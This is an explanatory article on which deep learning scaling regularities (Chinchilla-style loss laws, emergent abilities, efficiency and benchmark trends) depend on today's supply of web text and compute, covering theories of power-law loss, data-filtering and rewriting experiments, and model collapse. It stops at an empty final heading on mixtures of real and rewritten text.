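# Which deep learning regularities depend on today's supply of data and compute

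## The regularities, and what it means for one to depend on its era

Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, trains a large network of simple arithmetic operations by feeding it examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Researchers have described several regularities in how these models improve: prediction error falls smoothly as training grows in scale, some abilities seem to appear suddenly, the same result takes less computation each year, and benchmark scores rise at steady rates. All the measurements come from a period when fresh web text was abundant and the computation used to train the largest models grew about fivefold a year. Either condition could end, and the regularities do not all depend on them in the same way.

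### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, about three quarters of an English word. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in the model; large models have billions. At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token.

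Loss is the score for this task on text held back from training, and lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the standard version, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about one in seven.

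Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses. Kaplan and colleagues also gave a rule of thumb for it. Reading one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. With N parameters and D training tokens, that makes

C ≈ 6ND

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, so the rule gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on more than 32 trillion tokens. V4-Pro activates only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so the rule gives a little over 9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 16 times Chinchilla's figure.

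### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, training data or compute. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the results to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because the preceding text rarely determines the next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from a model too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too few tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more resources can remove.

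Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the published values fit them poorly, partly because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, though B is uncertain, with a standard error of about 1,300. For a model of Chinchilla's size and token count, these values give a loss of 1.974, made up of a floor of 1.817, 0.082 from limited size and 0.075 from limited data. Each doubling of the parameters would cut the remaining size term by about 21%, so the absolute gain shrinks each time.

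A compute budget fixes the product of N and D, so a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and tokens should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had put most of any increase in compute into model size. The refit puts the optimum at around 20 tokens per parameter.

The formula assumes that every training token is unique. D counts the tokens that a model sees in training, so it is the same for a trillion different tokens as for a hundred billion tokens read ten times. Hoffmann and colleagues did not need to distinguish these cases, because every run in their analysis stopped before completing a single pass over the text, or epoch. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) identify this assumption as what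 limits the formula's use once text is scarce.

### Four regularities and their conditions

Scaling laws are the best documented of the four patterns. Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss follows a smooth power law in model size, data or compute as long as the other two are not the bottleneck, with some of these trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Scores stay near chance until models reach some threshold of scale, then climb steeply. On a set of arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10^23 FLOP.

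Efficiency trends concern training methods. If a new method reaches a given loss with a third of the compute the old one needed, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. A single improvement can be modest. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) changed the rule that updates the parameters and found that the usual rule needed up to 1.4 times as much compute for the same loss. But improvements accumulate, and in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) put the overall gain at about 3.5× a year.

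The fourth regularity is the steady rate at which benchmark results improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when the model succeeds at half of such tasks. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures up to November 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models without such training gained 6 points a year.

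The supply of text in these years was large compared with what developers used. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised) estimated that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion, when the largest training sets had about 10 trillion. But according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), web text grows by only 3% a year, while the compute that developers use to train on it quadruples.

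Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Cheaper chips account for less of this growth than higher spending does. Performance per dollar has improved by about 1.49× a year since 2023, while the cost of training runs has risen by 3.5× a year. Multiplying these two rates gives roughly the observed total.

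A regularity is era-dependent if it fails, or its numbers change, when such conditions change. This can happen because the pattern holds only within a range of inputs, because it is a trend over time produced by steady growth in some input, or because it comes from the choice of metric or test.

### Laws that hold only within a range

A power law with a floor is a straight line on logarithmic axes once one subtracts the floor, but many other curves also look straight over a short enough range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) plots the scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann together. Their slopes are similar from about 10^18 or 10^19 FLOP up to 10^22, the range that contains most of the models in that study's data,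 but the laws diverge strongly on either side. An analyst could hardly have used data from the middle of that range to tell which law to trust at 10^25 FLOP.

The Chinchilla formula describes the original data well when researchers fit it to all of them, but extrapolation is a harder test. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fit the formula to runs that used less compute and tested it on runs that used more. The errors grew as the compute gap widened.

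Scarce text also takes the Chinchilla formula outside its range. Because the formula adds separate terms for model size and data, it implies that training on 100 million unique tokens instead of 400 million raises the loss by the same amount at every model size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on fixed stocks of text, repeating the text as needed, and found that the increase was larger for larger models. The loss was still predictable, since they could fit the results well with a different formula, in which the effect of data depends on model size.

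### Input laws and calendar trends

An input law links performance to inputs such as compute or data, while a calendar trend links performance to the date. Economists of technology encountered this distinction long before AI researchers did. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compares two rules for the cost of a product. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles. Under what the paper calls Moore's law, cost falls by a constant factor each year. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, and ω is the exponent in Wright's law, cost also follows a calendar trend with slope ωr, and the two rules cannot be distinguished from the data. Across 51 products and technologies, the two rules forecast about equally well because production mostly grew exponentially.

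Only a break in the input's growth can separate a calendar trend from an input law. The Second World War caused such a break in the production of military goods. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a study of that period in which growing production and a separate time trend contributed about equally to falling costs. It also cites technologies that kept improving exponentially even though patenting, a proxy for effort, did not grow exponentially. A calendar trend may therefore be partly independent of growth in the input.

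Suppose that a language model's reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute and the exponent is chosen for illustration. If compute grows 5× in a year, reducible loss falls by 7.7% (5^(−0.05) = 0.923). By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of newly sold AI chips currently grows 2.5× a year. If compute growth slowed to that rate, reducible loss would fall by 4.5% a year (2.5^(−0.05) = 0.955).

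| | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in reducible loss | 7.7% | 4.5% |
| Years to halve reducible loss | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Extra compute needed to halve it | about 1 million× | about 1 million× |

The last row is the input law, which is the same in both columns. If loss were plotted against compute, the points would stay on the line, but someone who plotted it against the date would see progress slow markedly and might conclude that scaling had stopped working.

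The exponent of 0.05 is probably too small for reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.050 for total loss, with no floor subtracted. Under the Chinchilla formula with compute-optimal training, the exponent for reducible loss is αβ/(α + β), or about 0.18 with the refitted values, which makes the yearly falls 25% and 15%. The relative slowdown hardly depends on the exponent. On a logarithmic scale, the slower trend has 57% of the original slope for any exponent, because 57% is the ratio of log 2.5 to log 5.

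The example also assumes that the supply of fresh text grows fast enough. With the refitted exponents, compute growth of 5× a year requires about 2.2× as many tokens each year. If the text ran out, the input law would change, and the calendar trend would slow even if compute kept growing fivefold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the time horizon. In their model, the horizon grows in proportion to the combined growth of training compute and efficiency, and efficiency improves through experiments that also need compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon, because efficiency growth slows too. They checked one part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share their training methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, with some levelling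 off at the top, and they do not consider the result decisive. The conclusion also assumes that compute, not research labour, limits the development of new methods. If AI systems doing research could raise efficiency without more compute, the horizon could keep growing through a compute slowdown.

### Patterns that come from the metric

Suppose a test question has a ten-token answer and gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently, passes about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per token it passes 11% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60%. The skill improves gradually, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Wei and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and found that on six tasks with apparent jumps, the loss was already improving in small models whose scores had not moved. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*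 (2025) quotes Schaeffer and colleagues, who went further. They attribute apparent emergence to nonlinear or discontinuous metrics, and expect smooth, predictable change with linear or continuous ones.

Scoring does not seem to explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gave to the correct option. Performance still began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain value.

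If abilities do appear at a given loss, the number of parameters at which they appear can still change, because the compute or model size needed to reach that loss depends on the text supply and the training method. Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities includes an example from MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. DeepMind's Gopher model rose above chance on 26 topics at 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla did so on 30 topics at 70 billion, with about the same compute and more than four times as much text.

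## Theories of why loss falls as a power law

A scaling law that fits ordinary web text may not fit filtered text, model-written text or protein sequences. If the power law comes from the statistics of the data, its exponent should change when the data change. If it comes from how networks store and learn things, the exponent should stay the same and only the coefficients, A and B in the Chinchilla formula, should change. With the refitted data exponent of 0.366, halving the data term takes 6.6 times as many tokens. An exponent of 0.25 would raise that to 16 times, but changing B would not affect it.

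### Components in order of size

Natural data vary a lot in a few respects and only slightly in many others. Across a set of photographs, overall brightness accounts for much of the variation, broad gradients for somewhat less, and each detail of fine texture for very little. Statisticians extract these components of variation from the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of measurements varies together. Each component has an eigenvalue, the variance along it, and the sorted list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. In many natural datasets, the spectrum falls roughly as a power law.

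Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, derived the scaling of loss from such a spectrum. The simplest case is a linear model learning to reproduce a target that is itself a weighted sum of the components, with weights of similar typical size. Let the i-th component have variance i^−(1+α). Each component that the model has not learned adds its variance to the squared error. If the model has learned the first n components perfectly and none of the others, the remaining error is proportional to

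Σ i^−(1+α) over all i > n ≈ ∫ x^−(1+α) dx from n to ∞ = n^−α / α

With α = 0.5, learning four times as many components halves the error, no matter how many the model already knows.

A linear model with N parameters can represent at most N components, and D examples can determine at most D of them, so the exponent is α whether parameters or data are scarce. This argument assumes that the components found in a finite sample match the true ones, which is reliable only when α is large. Bahri and colleagues obtained the same exponent without that assumption, using methods from statistical physics. Gradient descent also learns the largest components first, because each step shrinks the error along a component by a fraction proportional to its variance.

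The result applies to whichever resource is the bottleneck. The other resource still slightly affects the loss, but with an exponent of 1 for almost any data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls this trivial scaling.

Two experiments on image classifiers support a link between the exponent and the data. Bahri and colleagues found that the data exponent stayed the same when they merged the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader categories, but changed markedly when they added random noise to the images of a similar dataset. The exponent seems to depend more on the structure of the inputs than on their labels.

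The main weakness of this theory is that it assumes a linear model, in which the features are fixed in advance and training only sets their weights. A language model learns its own features, so the relevant spectrum might be that of the learned features, which nobody can determine directly from the raw text.

### Skills in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replace components with skills. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills, which they call quanta, such as knowing a fact or continuing a numbered list, and that a network either has a given skill or lacks it. If the k-th most common skill is useful on a fraction of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), and networks learn common skills first, the same sum as before gives a reducible loss proportional to n^−α after n skills.

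If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the model-size exponent is α. For data, suppose a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. The number of examples of the n-th skill in a dataset of D tokens is roughly proportional to D × n^−(α+1). Setting this number equal to τ shows that n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), so the data exponent is α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α.

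The refitted Chinchilla values do not fit this relation. A model-size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the refit gives 0.366.

The mechanism worked on an artificial dataset that Michaud and colleagues built from 500 small logic puzzles, whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, and different puzzles at different scales, while the average loss fell smoothly. This would reconcile smooth scaling laws with emergent abilities, since scores would jump on a benchmark that depends on one skill and rise gradually on one that depends on many.

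The evidence from real language is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took a small model from Pythia, a family of open models, and grouped 10,000 of its correct predictions by how similarly training on each would change the model's parameters, as a proxy for using the same skill. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, against the −1.08 expected from the family's scaling law. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, which means many other theories would have passed the same test. On most tokens the loss fell at several scales instead of dropping once, and they regard the discreteness of skills as probably their riskiest assumption.

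Skill frequencies also don't determine the exponent by themselves. The derivation for training time assumes that a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that this only makes sense for plain gradient descent. If skills are learned one after another and each takes about the same time, the exponent for training steps is α rather than α/(α+1). With α = 0.4, the same data would then give an exponent of 0.4 rather than 0.29.

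### Exponents calculated from language statistics

Neither account predicts an exponent for a particular body of text before anyone trains models on it at several scales. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using two measurable properties of text.

The correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, approximately as n^−β. A model has to detect these correlations in D tokens of training text, where random fluctuations are about D^−1/2 in size. Setting n^−β equal to D^−1/2 gives a distance of D^(1/(2β)), beyond which the correlation is smaller than the fluctuations. More text therefore lets the model use tokens further back.

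The other property is how much those earlier words help predict the next token. As the length n of the preceding text grows, uncertainty about the next token approaches a limit, with the gap shrinking as n^−γ. Substituting the usable distance for n gives a reducible loss proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)).

| Corpus | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
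| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

The learning curves of models trained from scratch on each corpus agreed with these predictions, with no fitted parameters. This is the most direct evidence that the exponent can depend on the text. Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ with trained models, so it is not quite a property of raw text, though several different architectures gave consistent values.

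The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for shallow networks, so the choice of network still matters. The tests covered distances of only a few tens of tokens. In WikiText, correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond. The theory implies that the exponent should change once a dataset is large enough to reveal correlations beyond that distance.

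*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion more abstractly. It starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank, and connects it to neural scaling through a chain of theorems.

### Power laws without power-law data

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) tests whether a scaling law requires power laws in the data by training transformers on random walks. The walks take place on a graph of 8,192 points, with about 50,000 pairs of points joined at random. Each step goes to one of the current point's neighbours, all equally likely, and the transformer has to predict the next point. The number of neighbours stays close to an average of 13, and the correlation between steps fades exponentially, so the data contain no power law.

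Although the graph's connections did not follow a power law, the loss did, with an exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The best power-law fits had errors about 7 and 24 times smaller than the best exponential fits. Rewiring the graph so that its connections also followed a power law, with a few heavily connected hubs, changed little.

Sampling noise can explain part of this result, since the error from estimating the walker's probabilities by simple counting falls as 1/D. But the measured data exponent was well below 1, and counting can't explain any dependence on model size. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws may form in the network's internal activations even when the input has none. In that case, a version of the spectral account could still hold, but the spectrum of the raw data would not be enough to predict the exponent.

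Their second experiment started from real web text and simplified it. They fitted a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current token alone, and transformers with one and two layers to the text. They then sampled new text from each model and trained fresh two-layer transformers on it.

| Source of the training text | Model-size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
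| One-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The model-size exponent roughly halved between bigram text and real text, so loss fell more slowly with model size on the more complex data. Nearly all of the change came in the first step. The last two rows have the same model-size exponent, perhaps because a two-layer learner cannot use what distinguishes real text from the output of a two-layer model. The data exponent changed less, and its differences are about as large as the spread between individual fits.

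So the data do affect the exponents, even though the loss can follow a power law without power laws in the data. The training setup also affects them. On the same web text, the model-size exponent was 0.35 instead of 0.50 with a more conventional rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates, longer contexts, and larger batches. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the fitted values were sensitive to the range of runs they included.

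### Exponents that the learner fixes

A second group of theories derives the exponents from the network. One starts from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. The overlaps cause errors, because activating one feature partly activates others. When many directions share a space of m dimensions, where m is the model's width, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m, so the error should be inversely proportional to the width.

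In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore trained toy networks on features with three different frequency distributions, only one of which was a power law. Under strong superposition, the exponent for width was close to 1 in all three cases. Under weak superposition, the network dropped the rare features, and the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did, much as in the skill theory. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) similarly reports that, without superposition, the exponent for training time depends on the statistics of the data.

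Four families of open language models had a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the prediction for strong superposition. But even under strong superposition, the exponent depends on the data if the frequency distribution is skewed enough. The measurements of overlap also come from the models' output layer, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that this does not identify the mechanism in the rest of the network.

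Another theory explains why loss falls as a power law of training time. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a function named softmax. The scores have to grow large to put nearly all the probability on one token. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, showed that when the correct probabilities are strongly peaked, the loss is proportional to 1/s, where s is the typical size of the scores. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/s². As a result, s grows as the cube root of time t, and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). This result depends on the data only in that the correct probabilities must be strongly peaked.

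In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) combine these results with a similar one for the number of layers. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of width, so an exponent of 1 for width becomes 1/3 for model size. If the model sees the text only once, the amount of data is proportional to training time, which gives an exponent of 1/3 for data too, and 1/6 for compute. In their view, changing the data or the architecture changes the coefficients but not the exponents.

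The refitted Chinchilla exponents are close to all three values, but the match depends on the form of the fit. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size in the Chinchilla data separately, most of the data exponents fell between 0.3 and 0.6.

The simplified-text experiment also seems to conflict with fixed exponents, since its model-size exponent changed by a factor of two with the data. It may not refute them, because the theory is meant for large, well-trained models with peaked predictions, and a bigram model leaves the next token very uncertain. Liu and Gore use the same distinction to explain why Cagnetta's exponents are so much lower than 1/3. They propose that exponents depend on the data early in training, while predictions are still fairly flat, and settle at 1/3 later. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because any exponent far from 1/3 could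 be attributed to early training.

### Filtered, repeated and non-text data

Some of the predictions below appear in the papers, and others follow from their assumptions.

| Theory | Filtered text | Repeated text | Non-text data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | New exponent if the filter changes how steeply the spectrum falls | Early passes count almost as new text, then the gains run out | Its own exponent, set by its own spectrum |
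| Skill frequency | New exponent if the filter changes how steeply skill frequencies fall | Cannot teach skills with too few distinct examples | Its own exponent, if skill frequencies follow a power law |
| Language statistics | New exponent, calculable from β and γ | Cannot extend the usable context | A prediction only if both statistics follow power laws |
| Fixed exponents | Same exponents, new coefficients | Works like new text if the stock is large and varied enough | Same exponents if the predictions are peaked |

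The theories differ most on whether repeating training data helps. Liu and Gore argue that training steps, not unique tokens, limit today's models, so training on the same text again could keep lowering the loss. In the skill and language-statistics theories, a second pass adds steps but no new examples, and doesn't reduce the sampling noise that hides correlations between distant tokens.

In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) calculated, for the linear case, how much larger a dataset would have to be for a single pass to match K passes over the original. For small K, the answer is almost exactly K times. For large K, it levels off at a value that grows with the size of the original dataset, logarithmically in the simplest setting and as a power of the size when the data follow Zipf's law. The logarithmic result depends on a constant learning rate, so it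 may not carry over to ordinary training, which lowers the rate over time. In their language-model runs, larger datasets could also be repeated more times before the gains ran out.

Theory is less conclusive about filtering. Over a short range of data, a change in the exponent is hard to distinguish from a change in the coefficient. Across a tenfold increase in data, raising the exponent from 0.33 to 0.37 lowers the data term by an extra 9%, which a slightly smaller coefficient would also do. The derivations also assume that the test text comes from the same source as the training text, and filtering breaks that assumption. If a filter keeps only simple, well-written prose, the loss on similar prose may fall faster while the loss on the rest of the web gets worse, and a developer cannot predict how much worse from a theory of the filtered text alone.

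## Experiments that filter, rewrite or synthesise the training text

The theories differ on whether a change in the training text changes the exponents of a scaling law or only its coefficients. Researchers can test this by preparing several versions of the same web text, training models of many sizes on each version, and fitting the Chinchilla formula separately to each version's results. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues did this with 23 versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026). They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, without repeating any text within a training run.

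### Exponents before and after each change

Fourteen of the datasets came from applying filters one after another. For the other nine, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages as encyclopedia-style articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. Ardalani and colleagues used these rewrites alone or mixed with the original pages. The runs on filtered data trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on up to 40 billion tokens, and the runs on rewritten data trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

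| Training text | Model-size exponent α | Data exponent β | Floor E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter runs** | | | |
| Starting text, selected only by how well a model predicts it | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages also removed | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Badly formatted pages also removed | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Exact duplicates also removed | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Near-duplicates also removed | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
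| **Rewriting runs** | | | |
| Web text | 0.38 | 0.32 | 1.42 |
| One third questions and answers | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| Two thirds questions and answers | 0.48 | 0.34 | 1.53 |
| Only questions and answers | 0.47 | 0.29 | 1.43 |

These values are for the curves that Ardalani and colleagues used in their projections. Their appendix also lists different values, such as 0.35 and 0.25 for the starting text, and does not explain the discrepancy.

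In the filter runs, the model-size exponent (α) rose and the data exponent (β) fell. The optimal number of tokens per parameter for a compute budget C grows as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If the exponents are equal, this ratio is constant, as in the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. For the starting text, ten times as much compute raises the ratio by only 11%. After offensive pages are removed, it raises the ratio 2.5 times. If compute grew 5× a year, the tokens needed would then grow 3.1× a year, compared with 2.3× for the starting text, so filtering would increase the demand for text as well as reduce the supply.

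When extrapolated to the compute that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the optimal ratio differed between filtered datasets by a factor of up to 182. This extrapolation is very long, because Meta used about 20,000 times as much compute as it takes to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 billion tokens, the upper end of the filter runs.

### Why a changed exponent matters more at large scale

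Lowering a coefficient reduces its term of the loss by the same fraction at every scale, while raising an exponent reduces it by a fraction that grows with scale. The mix that is one third questions and answers has a slightly worse data coefficient than plain web text (4,791 versus 4,202) but a slightly better exponent (0.341 versus 0.321).

| Training tokens | Data term, compared with web text | Web tokens needed to match it |
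|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% lower | 2.4 billion |
| 100 billion | 31% lower | 320 billion |
| 10 trillion | 37% lower | 43 trillion |

If only the coefficient had changed, the mix would be worth the same multiple of web text in every row.

However, text with a better exponent may become the better choice only at a scale that is out of reach. Removing exact duplicates worsened the data exponent from 0.23 to 0.16 but made the coefficient about ten times smaller, so the deduplicated text has the lower data term up to several trillion tokens. Across the 23 datasets, coefficients and exponents tended to rise together, so the fitted curves often cross, and the best text for a small run may not be the best for a large one.

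### How far to trust the fitted values

The loss floors fitted to the filter runs are implausibly low. The Chinchilla refit has a floor of 1.82, and a floor near zero would mean that a large enough model could predict text almost perfectly. When a fit puts the floor too low, a flatter power law has to account for the levelling-off of the loss, so the exponent comes out too small. This may partly explain why the data exponent for largely unprocessed web text is 0.23 in the filter runs and 0.32 in the rewriting runs.

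Ardalani and colleagues investigated this problem and found that 59% of the fits, across 299 pairs of training and test text, had a floor close to zero. This failure was more common when the two texts were very different or when there were too few large runs. A penalty that kept the floor near a plausible value reduced the failures to 3%, and the differences between datasets remained. The exponents therefore probably depend on the text, but their individual values are unreliable. The projected savings are unreliable too. Removing exact duplicates, which shrinks the dataset by only 17%, supposedly cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100, and removing near-duplicates supposedly cuts it by another factor of 10. Together these would make a factor of 1,000, but the stated total is 300.

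The changes also don't match the simplest version of the skill-frequency theory, in which word frequencies stand in for skill frequencies. The steepness of the word-frequency distribution had a weak negative correlation with the model-size exponent (−0.37) and almost none with the data exponent. Word counts may be too crude a measure of skills.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed a single subject from the training text. As compute grew, loss on that subject fell with a smaller exponent than it did without filtering. The exponent here depends on how the training text relates to the test text, which a formula containing only parameter count N and token count D cannot express.

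### Filtering hard or having enough text

Filters discard most of the text in a web crawl. The DCLM-Baseline dataset, for example, keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens out of 240 trillion. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a trillion parameters should train on 20 trillion tokens, more than five times what DCLM-Baseline contains. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether such filtering still helps when compute is plentiful and text is scarce.

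They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from that crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text as needed, and compared the lowest losses. At 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions looked likely to stay ahead of the unfiltered sample however long training continued. At 330 million parameters and above, the unfiltered sample overtook all five.

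Larger models can benefit from less filtering for two reasons. The strictest filter leaves only 14 million tokens, and repeating them soon stops helping. Also, a small model has to use limited capacity on junk, while a large one can learn both the junk and the good text. To test the second reason, Mohri and colleagues added web documents with the words in random order. These documents hurt the smallest model, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with them in all but the most extreme mix. A shuffled document still contains information about which words occur together.

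The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the amount of text available. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over a 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extrapolating to the full crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would beat RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13% of the text, at around 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times their figure for the largest current runs, a level that would take almost five years to reach if compute grew fivefold each year. The full crawl is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample, so the date is very uncertain. It is more credible that filtering helps while compute is scarce relative to text, and therefore that its benefit depends on the current supply of both.

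*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also found that training on unique unfiltered text worked better than repeating strictly filtered text, but concluded that a moderate filter with some repetition would probably work better than either. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), scarce text, including strictly filtered text, can be repeated much more without harm when it is mixed with generic text.

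The crossing curves suggest that filtering gains found in small models often don't persist in large ones. But *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) ranked filters in screening runs on 42.8 billion tokens and found a consistent order in larger runs. These results are compatible because a small run may correctly identify the better of two filters while text is plentiful, yet provide little evidence about whether to filter at all once the text has to be repeated.

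Developers can also rewrite poor text instead of discarding it. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German language model for phones whose developers had another model rephrase 84 billion tokens of low-rated web text. Training on the rephrased text worked about as well as training on text originally rated higher.

### Model collapse

Text written or rewritten by models is the main proposed replacement for fresh web text. The best-known objection is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a loss of information over successive generations of models.

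Suppose a model learns from M samples of text and generates M new ones, and the next model learns only from those. If each new sample has a 1/M chance of containing a particular fact, the chance that none of them contains it is about 37%, since (1 − 1/M)^M ≈ 0.37. The loss is permanent because a model that has never seen the fact cannot pass it on. Facts that survive can be lost in the same way in the next generation. Rare material disappears first. In the simplest mathematical version, the process ends with every sample identical. Models that are too small or imperfectly trained add further errors.

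Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later generation on the output of the one before. Performance on the original text declined, but the decline was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replied that synthetic text would accumulate alongside real text instead of replacing it, and found that collapse then no longer occurred. The rare fact stays in the original samples, where every later model can learn it. Avoiding collapse this way depends on keeping an archive of human text, which developers already have. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a different remedy, adding new real data in every round, which would become harder if new human text ran short.

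*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on an accumulated mixture of real and synthetic data can avoid collapse and still be worse than one trained only on real data.

### Mixtures of real and rewritten text

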